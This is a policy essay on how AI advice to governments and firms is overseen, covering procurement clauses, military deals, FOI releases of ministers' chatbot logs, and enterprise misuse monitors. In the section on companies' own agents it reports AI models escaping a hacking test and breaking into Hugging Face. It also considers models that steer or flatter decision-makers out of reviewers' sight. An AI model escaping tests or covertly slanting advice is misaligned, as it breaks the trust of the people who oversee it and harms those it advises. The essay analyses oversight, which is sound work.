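Both drafts did require suppliers to give some attention to the model's own behavior. The requirement goes back to an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, which limited federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). GSA's March draft told suppliers to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system was "developed and monitored" in accordance with these "unbiased AI principles". The June draft removed the reference to commercial efforts and required suppliers to ensure this.

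The drafts avoided most of the apparent conflict between the duty to monitor for bias and the ban on reading conversations by exempting the answers officials received. Suppliers had to evaluate the system's outputs regularly against verified factual sources, "excluding Data Outputs", which GSA defined to include whatever the model generates under the contract. A supplier could therefore meet the duty by writing its own test questions and grading the model's replies.

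Such tests can reveal slant without anyone reading a minister's messages. Suppose a model recommends the fuel-tax cut when the prompt describes the government as left-wing and opposes it when the prompt describes the government as right-wing. A tester could discover this with pairs of prompts that differ only in that description. But the tester will find only the kinds of slant he thinks to test for, and the result applies to real advice only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

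The principles also did not cover all slanted advice. They concerned factual accuracy and "ideological dogmas", but a model could nudge departments toward buying more AI services using true statements and no partisan language. Other parts of the June draft came closer to covering this. They required suppliers to provide documentation of "known biases", including commercial ones, on request, and to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias or made the answers less truthful. A developer that found such a problem in its consumer conversations could have been obliged to report it through the supplier. This would have been valuable because the developer can study many more consumer conversations than government ones.

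The final clause appears to drop the duty to monitor. According to Mondaq, a single obligation replaces the principles. The sentence FedScoop quotes requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy and objectivity, but doesn't mention monitoring.

Suppliers had some good arguments against the old wording. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that no current model is guaranteed to give truthful answers. It also said there is no objective test for "neutral" or "nonpartisan", and that a reseller can't control how the developer trained the model. These are strong objections to making suppliers liable for every lapse, but weaker ones to regular checking, since a reseller can sample a model's answers without being able to retrain it. The Coalition said that suppliers could document "output sampling".

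Under the final clause, the government may run its own automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The March draft gave more detail. Agencies would run their own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on the live system that government users had. They would not have to show the developer the questions, so the developer couldn't train the model on them.

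This is the closest the clause comes to a test for slanted advice, and it's a sensible one. But it is optional, so an agency could buy a model, never test it and still comply.

The final clause also gives some help to anyone examining a particular answer. It requires a system that searches for documents or works through several steps to provide a summary of the steps it records, including in an audit trail that administrators can retrieve. For the fuel-tax advice, the trail might show that the model consulted five studies that all favoured a cut, but not necessarily why it chose them. MeriTalk notes that the requirement covers recorded steps, not the model's internal reasoning.

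The reporting rules depend on somebody noticing a problem. A supplier must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of it, but a supplier that never reads the AI's answers is unlikely to have that knowledge. Security incidents must also be reported within 72 hours, but they concern the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, which a persuasive but one-sided briefing doesn't obviously threaten. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had asked GSA to define AI incidents separately from ordinary security incidents. A definition that included misleading advice would have given agencies and suppliers a clearer reason to report it.

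### Two accounts of classified networks

Classified military work can fall outside these rules. The GSA clause applies to what agencies buy through GSA's contracts, so it wouldn't cover a developer's direct agreement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Crowell & Moring notes that the White House guidance on unbiased AI also exempts national security systems managed by that department. What a developer can see on a classified network therefore depends largely on its agreement with the department. Anthropic and OpenAI have described very different positions.

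In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it can't see or control its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that it has no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* reports. The filing was part of a dispute over the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon contended that the company was getting inappropriately involved in how the military uses its technology. The dispute grew out of the limits in Anthropic's usage policy, which rules out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

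The claim helps Anthropic's case, because a company that can't reach its model can't use it to disrupt a military operation. So the filing alone would be fairly weak evidence. But Anthropic had already said in its February risk report that it had limited visibility into government use. That admission made its safety assessment less convincing, so Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate. Together, the two statements make the claim quite believable, at least for Anthropic's arrangement at the time.

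If the claim is accurate, Anthropic can't check whether a classified customer obeys its ban on mass surveillance, and its staff couldn't notice the model steering an officer's decisions. Anthropic also said that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. That helps, but such tests can't show what a model later tells a particular commander, and the Pentagon may not test for slanted advice.

By the time of the filing, the appeals court had refused to pause the designation, but a judge in California had granted Anthropic's request in a parallel case. During the litigation, the company could continue to work with other government agencies but could not take part in new Pentagon contracts. Axios reported that the next hearing would be on May 19.

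On February 28, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes some of the contract, which lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" within certain limits. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval. The department may not use it for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information.

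Two days later, OpenAI and the department added language ruling out intentional domestic surveillance, including the use of commercially bought personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These changes clarify what the department may do, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new text could be hard to enforce through software, because a classifier can flag a request to track someone but may not be able to identify the officer's reason for it.

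OpenAI's own description of the deal says that it can monitor the system, but none of the quoted contract language gives it a right to do so. OpenAI says that its models will run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it operates and controls. A safety stack is the set of safeguards around a model, including software that checks what goes in and out. The cloud restriction matters because a copy of the model on a device in the field could run without those checks. OpenAI says that it can run and update classifiers to verify independently that the department stays within the limits. It also says that engineers with security clearances will help the government, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop".

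These may well be contract terms, since OpenAI lists them under what the agreement includes, but an outsider can't confirm that from the quoted passages, which come from OpenAI. The company cites no outside audit of the classifiers and doesn't say what share of conversations they scan, who receives an alert, or whether the text can leave the classified network. It also doesn't say how often the researchers read conversations, so "in the loop" could mean anything from daily transcript review to an occasional meeting.

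OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and it says the claim is based on "what we know". Anthropic's filing gives the claim some support, because a developer that can't see how its model is used has to rely heavily on its written usage policy and the customer's cooperation.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, a developer may have more access on a classified military network than on GSA's USAi platform, even though the military work is more sensitive. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards on the military network itself and has staff with security clearances, whereas GSA keeps developers outside its platform and says they can't see the prompts at all.

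Even so, the access would help with slanted advice only if OpenAI looked for it. The classifiers it describes enforce limits on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, so they mainly check how the department uses the model. The alignment researchers are more likely to find slanted advice, because their field includes studying how models behave. If OpenAI really has full discretion over the safety stack, it could also add a check for slanted advice without renegotiating the contract, but its announcement doesn't mention one.

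The limit on high-stakes decisions requires a human to make certain decisions but doesn't require anyone to check the advice behind them, so it would not fill the gap. If a model persuaded a commander to order a strike by leaving out the evidence against it, the commander would still have made the decision, and the model would have complied with the limit.

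## What happens when ministers and officials use ordinary chatbots?

When a minister uses a personal ChatGPT account for public work, nobody monitors the conversation very well. OpenAI scans it like any other consumer chat but may not know who she is, and her department may have no copy.

The model may have better information than either of them, because people often mention their job to get a more useful answer. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, began one prompt with "I'm Secretary of State for science, innovation and technology in the United Kingdom". That sentence would be enough for a model that treated powerful people differently to identify him as one. A misuse classifier would presumably not flag the prompt, because Kyle was asking which podcasts he should appear on.

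### The Kyle logs

The public can read that prompt because Chris Stokel-Walker, a freelance journalist, made a freedom of information request for Kyle's full ChatGPT history. Kyle had told the website PoliticsHome that ChatGPT could be "a very good tutor" on subjects he struggled to understand, Eastern Eye reports. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), received the request on January 14, 2025, and Stokel-Walker wrote about the logs for New Scientist.

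DSIT refused on February 11. In *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), the department explained that the account mixed personal and official conversations and that only the official ones were open to disclosure. OpenAI supplies a user's history as a web page of the chats, a data file of metadata about them, and any attachments. DSIT said that making the data file readable and picking out the official part would cost more than £600, the legal limit for a central government department, equivalent to 24 hours of work.

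But the department also suggested a request it could afford to answer, one for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses Kyle had made as secretary of state. DSIT received a request in those words the same day and granted it on March 11.

DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts would suit him, which of them had the most listeners, and why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were slow to adopt AI. He asked twice what "digital inclusion" means, and he wanted simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. Eastern Eye reports that scientists consulted by New Scientist were impressed with the answers, and that one called the definition of quantum "surprisingly good". Experts therefore checked some of a minister's AI advice, but the comments Eastern Eye quotes concern physics, where a slanted answer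 is unlikely.

A slant would matter more in the answer about small businesses. ChatGPT listed ten reasons for slow adoption, including cost, missing skills and data protection law, and suggested five remedies, one of them government grants and subsidies. The London Freelance Branch of a journalists' union asked in *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?* whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest, since he was consulting ChatGPT about expanding the market for products like it.

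That is a reasonable worry, though Kyle had asked only why adoption was slow. The answer includes the point that costs may look too high to firms with thin margins, but no explicit statement that some firms might be right to wait. This omission could reflect a slant toward the developer's commercial interests. It could equally be an ordinary response to a question framed around slow adoption as a problem, and a human consultant might have written much the same list.

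A reviewer can't tell from the released text whether ChatGPT gives the same list to a shop owner, or whether it had Kyle's job title when it answered him. The plain text copy has no dates and doesn't show where one conversation ended and the next began. The question about small businesses may have followed the one about podcasts in the same chat, or Kyle may have asked it months later in a new one. The metadata would probably have helped, but it was the expensive part of the export, and the wording DSIT suggested left it out.

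### When a personal chat is a public record

Stokel-Walker had argued that it shouldn't matter if Kyle owned the account personally, and DSIT's reply was consistent with this. The Freedom of Information Act covers information that another person holds on a public authority's behalf, and DSIT treated Kyle as such a person. On that reading, the Act covered a conversation if it concerned the department's work.

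The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran thinks Irish law would probably have a similar effect. Its *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information* notes that Irish guidance already covers official records on private email accounts and devices, provided the public body has a legal right to obtain them.

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later put the principle into guidance, which ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) announced on May 6. As the title suggests, the ICO was mostly concerned with members of the public who use AI to write their requests. But ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* also covers what officials do with AI:

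- If staff use AI for work, the Act applies to both the output and the prompts.
- If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them.
- The authority should move official material from the tool into its own records system and set a suitable retention period.

The ICO says the guidance doesn't change the law, so the same rules should apply to conversations that took place before May 2026.

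The duty to search is only useful if the tool saved the conversations. Sanford (2025) reports in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham in Washington state, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude in her job. Her conversations did not appear in a records release because she hadn't logged in and the chats weren't saved. Lund described the work as "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in. If a British minister used a chatbot without logging in and the chats weren't saved, her department would have nothing to search.

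### The requests that followed

After the Kyle release, other people asked for more. DSIT published five replies on April 10, 2025, and none contained a new conversation.

- One person asked for the prompts and answers of four other DSIT ministers, covering ChatGPT and other generative AI. DSIT (2025) said it held relevant information but refused the request as vexatious, because sorting the material would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on it.
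- Another asked for every DSIT minister's official ChatGPT use since July 2024. DSIT (2025) pointed to the Kyle release and said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity.
- A request for ministers' conversations through government email accounts, from December 2024 to mid-March 2025, produced the answer "no information held" in DSIT's *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025).
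- A request covering all UK ministers failed on cost. According to DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), even finding out whether the department held such records would take more than 24 hours.
- DSIT (2025) also refused a request for its own staff's chatbot records.

The first two replies seem to conflict, since DSIT said it held information about the four ministers but also that they hadn't used ChatGPT officially. The ministers may have used a different AI product, or the search may have found emails about chatbots but no chatbot conversations. DSIT said much of what it found was unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, which makes the second explanation more likely.

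The email reply is also easy to misread. DSIT had released Kyle's conversations only a month earlier, so "no information held" can't have meant that none of its ministers used ChatGPT. Kyle presumably signed up with a private address or had the conversations before December. An accurate reply can mislead a requester who guesses wrong about the account or the dates.

Some negative replies are based on what the official does or says he does. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, said it held no ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude records for the National Statistician because he didn't use those services. That may well be true, but an outsider can't easily check it.

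Someone asked the Scottish Government for everything its ministers had put to ChatGPT since the start of 2024, and later asked how many times their government devices had accessed it. The government's reply, *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025), put the number at zero. However, the government keeps access logs for these devices for only six months. It replied on April 25, 2025, so the logs would have gone back only to about late October 2024, missing most of that year. They also wouldn't show what ministers did on their own phones or whether they used another chatbot.

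The same reply shows that an access log doesn't record what a chatbot says. If the count had been twelve, the government would have known that somebody opened ChatGPT twelve times, but it would still have needed the minister's account to find out what ChatGPT told her.

In June 2026, the UK government said that Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, don't personally use chatbots in their ministerial business. Tech.eu reports that both use AI privately, and Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. The distinction between ministerial and private use matters in freedom of information law because DSIT counts only official conversations as its records. It matters less for influence, since what a minister learns from a chatbot in private can still affect his official decisions.

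The government also said it uses AI tools to support the work these ministers direct. So a minister who never uses a chatbot may still read advice written with the help of AI, and a search of her own accounts would not show this.

### What fuller logs can show

Local governments in Washington state have released much more. Sanford, a reporter for the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, describes requests to nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. The requests produced thousands of pages, including records from nearly every department in Bellingham and Everett, but none from elected officials. Some logs end with the user asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, which suggests that employees gathered their own records. If so, their city may have had to trust them to hand over everything.

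Reading the full conversations revealed some bad advice. In Everett, ChatGPT summarised public comments on the city's development plan and reported "significant concerns" about the pace of growth. The employee checked the 29 comments and found that their overall tone favoured more housing. ChatGPT also praised a proposed zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood as "thoughtfully designed". These look like ordinary error and flattery, and nothing suggests that the model had a goal of its own. But a reviewer would want to find a summary that presents supporters as critics, because it could change a council's decision without containing an obviously false number.

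In this case, the log made the error easy to find because the employee had already objected to it. If she had accepted the summary, a journalist would have had to read the comments to notice the error.

The logs also contained apparent misuse by an employee. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that an employee preparing to buy billing software asked ChatGPT for a requirement that would rule out one company "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT wrote one without objection, and the city used it word for word. A rival won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with a bid $1 million higher than the excluded company's. At the time of the report, there had been no finding of wrongdoing against the employee, and Lund said there was more context than the messages showed.

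The employee wrote the prompts in March 2025 and Lund approved the contract in June. The city started its investigation only after the reporters got in touch in December. Even journalists looking for a story can take a long time to see what is wrong with a transcript. The reporters had apparently held the messages for several months by December, since KNKX says the messages came from the records behind its earlier reporting. Sanford's August article mentions, without suggesting wrongdoing, that city staff used ChatGPT to write evaluation matrices for contracts.

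### A prime minister's second opinion

For more senior politicians, the only evidence may be what they choose to tell a newspaper. In 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, quotes his examples of questions he asks: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

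Critics said Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and technology experts worried about inaccurate answers and sensitive information reaching OpenAI. Kristersson's press secretary replied that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbots, which served "more as a sounding board".

That addresses the worry about leaks but not the one about influence. A question that is harmless to disclose can still lead to advice that matters a great deal. If a prime minister asks whether he should reverse a policy and the model leaves out the best reason to keep it, the omission could sway his decision without any secret being leaked. Using two chatbots from different developers might help a little, if he asks both the same question and notices when they disagree. Min doesn't report whether he does this.

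### The alarms at CISA

The case at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US federal networks, did set off alarms. Madhu Gottumukkala became its acting director in May 2025. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but he asked for special permission to use it. He then uploaded contracting documents to the public version, according to unnamed officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). The documents weren't classified but were marked "for official use only".

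The officials said that security sensors detected the uploads in August and produced several automatic warnings in the first week alone. Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any damage, but TechRepublic could not establish what they concluded. The episode became public only when Politico reported it on January 27, 2026.

CISA disputes part of this. It says Gottumukkala had permission, used ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and stopped in mid-July. If he stopped then and the sensors raised the alarm in August, they did so at least two weeks after he last used it. Otherwise, one of the dates is wrong.

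The alarms detected government data going to an outside company, and they worked in the sense that senior people found out and asked questions. If Gottumukkala had instead typed a question about cyber policy from memory, with no document attached, the sensors would have had much less to detect, and ChatGPT could have given him terrible advice without triggering an alarm.

Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, also focused on the leak. He sent Gottumukkala eight questions, in which he requested every uploaded document and the findings of the review, and asked whether anyone had told OpenAI to remove the files. He didn't specifically ask what ChatGPT had told the acting director or whether CISA had acted on it, although his request for "all records" on the scope of the use might cover the conversations. These priorities were reasonable for a suspected leak, but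 they mean that even a senator investigating the incident might never see the advice.

### On a minister's own phone

If a minister uses a personal ChatGPT account to ask about fuel tax, on her own phone and mobile connection, the checks would work roughly as follows.

| Check | What it can detect | Would it cover her phone? |
|---|---|---|
| Records request | Whatever the saved conversation contains, if someone asks and reads it | In British law, yes, but the department may need her to supply the record |
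| Government device log | That a device opened ChatGPT | No |
| Data-loss alarm | Sensitive material leaving a government network | No |
| Developer's misuse scan | Harmful behaviour by the user | Yes |

The developer's scan is the only automatic check in the table that covers her phone, and it can catch officials. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but a few weeks later the user asked it to polish a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI linked the account to Chinese law enforcement, traced some of the campaign's hashtags to posts on X and other sites, and banned the user.

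OpenAI's investigators can sometimes work out from a user's messages that he is an official. In one case, they had a reason to look because the user was trying to smear a politician. A minister who asks about fuel tax gives them no such reason, even if she states her job in the first line.

OpenAI could search for sentences like Kyle's and check whether people who call themselves ministers get different advice from everyone else. The search would also find students, novelists and liars, since ChatGPT doesn't check job titles. The test would still work, because a model that flatters or steers ministers would probably do the same to a convincing impostor. The bigger problem is that OpenAI would be gathering real ministers' private conversations in one place, and it is a foreign company to many of them.

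## What is monitored when firms use AI?

When a firm buys AI for its staff, its compliance and security teams may check the conversations for employees who break its rules, and the developer, or the cloud company that runs the model, may scan them for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed for much of 2026 about how much text a developer has to keep for this scanning. By November, both had begun rolling out designs in which the customer can hold the text and the developer gets only an alert.

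A haulage company's chief executive might ask a model whether to buy next year's diesel now or wait for a possible fuel-tax cut. Bad advice could cost the company a lot of money, but the question is not improper.

### The firm's own logs

What the firm can see depends on the product it buys. With ChatGPT Enterprise, a haulage company could presumably use the Compliance API to send whole conversations to its own compliance staff, as the US Treasury sends them to its security centre. Anthropic's newest system for firms exports much less. Its alerts contain no prompts or responses, and customers can feed the alerts into the software that collects security warnings from across their systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

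Compliance staff mostly look for problems caused by employees. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic writes that firms "have long applied monitoring for insider risk", and that many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A compliance officer at a bank might therefore search for a client's name near the word "merger". His counterpart at the haulage company might search for customer lists or drivers' medical records. Those searches would not find the diesel question, and he would probably want a good reason before opening his chief executive's chats.

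### Zero data retention in practice

How much the developer can see depends first on whether it may keep the text. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses from eligible customers after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. These customers use the model through the API, which lets a firm's own software send it requests.

The developer still monitors these requests. OpenAI's automated systems check each interaction separately, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's real-time classifiers also work without stored text. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's response, or occasionally stop the response altogether, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*.

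Zero data retention also has exceptions:

- OpenAI's stored conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs follow separate rules, as Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* points out. So does anything the model sends to another company's service.
- OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.
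- The customer can keep whatever it likes. Zero data retention binds only the developer.

The last point matters most for the haulage company. If it keeps no log of its own, the chief executive's memory will probably be the only record of the diesel advice.

### The dispute over 30 days

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models on June 9, when it designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "covered models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and create elevated risk if misused. Firms that wanted to use them had to let their prompts and responses be stored for at least 30 days, even if they bought access through a cloud company.

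The change affected only firms that had zero data retention, because consumer accounts and Claude's chat product for enterprises already kept conversations.

In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. A person might send hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one gets through, or a spying campaign might look like ordinary programming until someone sees all of it. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If software flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

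Anthropic expected customers to dislike this. It said in its August risk report that the policy posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would find patterns across conversations while it continued to offer zero data retention. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could be innocent research, but together they might suggest a planned attack.

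Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that checking one interaction at a time was no longer enough, but disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

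This agreement somewhat strengthens the case for longer monitoring, since OpenAI had a commercial reason to say that zero data retention already worked well. But neither company said in its announcement how many attacks longer monitoring has caught that single checks missed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that it needs 30 days in particular.

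On September 1, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the monitored text in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention.

That interim offer is a little at odds with the original argument, because it let some firms use the same models without retention only weeks after Anthropic had called retention essential. Real-time classifiers still covered those firms, and Anthropic may have thought a few months of weaker monitoring at established companies was a tolerable risk. It may also have worried about losing them to OpenAI.

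Anthropic designated more covered models on August 31 and again on November 9, when it added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It extended the temporary offer to Fable 5.2, but only for eligible firms' internal applications.

### What firms can use now

EFS entered public beta on November 23. Eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's developer platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's platform the beta covers requests through the Messages API, the basic channel for sending prompts to Claude, but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents.

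Anthropic said in September that EFS would also support Claude Enterprise, the chat product for office staff, but Help Net Security's list of platforms in the beta doesn't include it. So Anthropic's ordinary retention rules probably still apply if the haulage executive types her question into Claude Enterprise. EFS would be more likely to cover her if her company had built its own assistant on the API.

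OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, as planned, according to the technology site iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that by late November, OpenAI's product page listed it with zero data retention in a package for firms.

Neither of these November articles mentions the technical white paper that OpenAI promised for September, but that is only weak evidence that OpenAI hasn't published it.

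The paper would be useful because OpenAI's claim needs explaining. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, yet its software has to read the text to scan it. The text must therefore become readable somewhere, and the customer has to trust whatever happens there. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the relevant team at OpenAI, describes some possible methods in a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One is confidential computing, in which a protected part of a computer's hardware processes the data where the machine's operator cannot access it. Another is remote attestation, in which the machine proves exactly which software it is running.

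Tetali also lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A customer might approve a scanner that looks for cyberattacks and find six months later that a new version also looks for something else. A new proof would show that the software had changed, but the customer would still need to learn what the change did.

OpenAI is testing the other half of the package, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that it would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model is processing them.

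The table compares the three designs that look for patterns across conversations.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's storage | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
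| What the developer receives | The text, for automated review | The category and severity of the alert | An alert with some metadata |
| Who reads a flagged conversation | A few approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the software looks for | Repeated attempts to get past refusals, espionage, extortion | Repeated probing, coordinated accounts, disguised threats, agents that exceed their authority | Cyber and biological weapons work, stolen credentials, agents that exceed the user's intentions |

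The EFS column describes a setup in which the customer has turned everything on. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a firm could choose one without the others.

Cloud companies have a larger role than the table shows. When a firm uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the EFS safeguards, and the data never leaves that provider's environment. The retained text also stayed with Amazon or Google under the June policy. A firm may therefore have a contract with one company, use a model from another and be monitored by software from both. Under EFS, neither company's staff can read the conversations.

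These designs may also bring AI into more sensitive work. One customer quoted in Anthropic's September announcement said the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it otherwise couldn't. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner said in CBINEWS that she expected such designs to make adoption easier in finance and healthcare. If she is right, more of the most important advice will pass through systems in which only the customer can read it.

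### What happens after an alert

With EFS, Anthropic's software runs what Metz describes as "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored conversations. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a file called a Safety Case. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the file contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations. The customer's security team reviews those conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

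It isn't obvious how the team reads the conversations. Exame reports that EFS stores the safety records in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Most likely, the team uses the identification numbers to look up the conversations in the firm's ordinary logs. If so, EFS works much better for a firm that also keeps good logs. A firm without them might learn that conversation 4817 looked like preparation for a cyberattack and have no easy way to open it.

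The firm also has to pay people to deal with the alerts. Neither company publishes a false alarm rate for these systems, but some invented numbers give an idea of the work:

- 50,000 bank employees × 20 conversations each = 1 million conversations a day
- 1 million × a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 = 100 false alarms a day
- 100 × 15 minutes = 25 hours of reading a day

If each reviewer read for six hours a day, the bank would need just over four reviewers for the false alarms alone, which is a small number for a large bank. On the same assumptions, a haulage company with 50 office staff would get one false alarm every ten days. It could easily read them all, but it might have no one who can tell a cyberattack from an ordinary software repair.

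OpenAI can use its signal, a category label, to decide whether to act against a customer, but it cannot see the text of the conversation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that the company has said little about how it will handle false positives. A customer can appeal by sharing the conversation, but a guilty customer can decline, and OpenAI then has to either punish the firm based on the label alone or take no action.

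The customer holds the text of the conversations, while the people who know most about misuse and model behaviour work for the developer. In many cases this is a reasonable tradeoff for confidentiality. Banks have large security teams, and a developer's reviewer might not recognise a suspicious trade. But if Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude gave bad advice at a hundred firms, it would have to ask each of them.

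### How AI companies monitor their own agents

AI companies also use AI themselves, increasingly as agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A developer does not need permission to monitor its own agents. In principle, it can record every command, every connection to another machine and any reasoning the agent writes down, and a second model can compare that record with what the agent is allowed to do.

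Firms with good access haven't always detected incidents quickly. The Indian Express reports that in July, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it date the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had likely carried it out. Anthropic took months to notice the first of its similar incidents.

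The records were much more useful once people knew what to look for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack separately and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined it. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. So a careful reader of the records could form a view about the agents' motives as well as their actions. A reviewer of slanted advice would want to reach the same sort of conclusion, but a slanted briefing might not give them a starting point the way a break-in at another company does.

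Both companies have since brought in outsiders. Anthropic said in September that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols include a secure workspace on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing results. The assessments could show whether OpenAI's monitors work, which outsiders have mostly had to take on trust.

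### Agents that act and models that advise

The companies say their priority is models that can act. OpenAI's example of a risk that develops over time is an agent that keeps going after someone tells it to stop. Anthropic warns about agents that behave destructively without instructions, and says its customers want help monitoring agents. The public products follow the same approach. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents that work across a user's apps, and its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before they act.

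It makes sense to prioritize monitoring AI agents' actions over monitoring AI advice. Agents have broken into real companies, while nobody has documented a case of a model deliberately steering an executive. Actions are also easier to judge than opinions. For example, a firm can check whether an agent had permission to open a database.

But it leaves advice largely unmonitored. If the haulage executive asked a dot to buy the diesel, OpenAI's check should come before the purchase. If ChatGPT persuaded her to buy it, she would place the order herself, and no equivalent check would apply. The company's purchasing system would record that an authorised person had spent the money. Its finance director might question the price, but he probably wouldn't ask which considerations the model had left out, and he might have asked the same model the same question she did.

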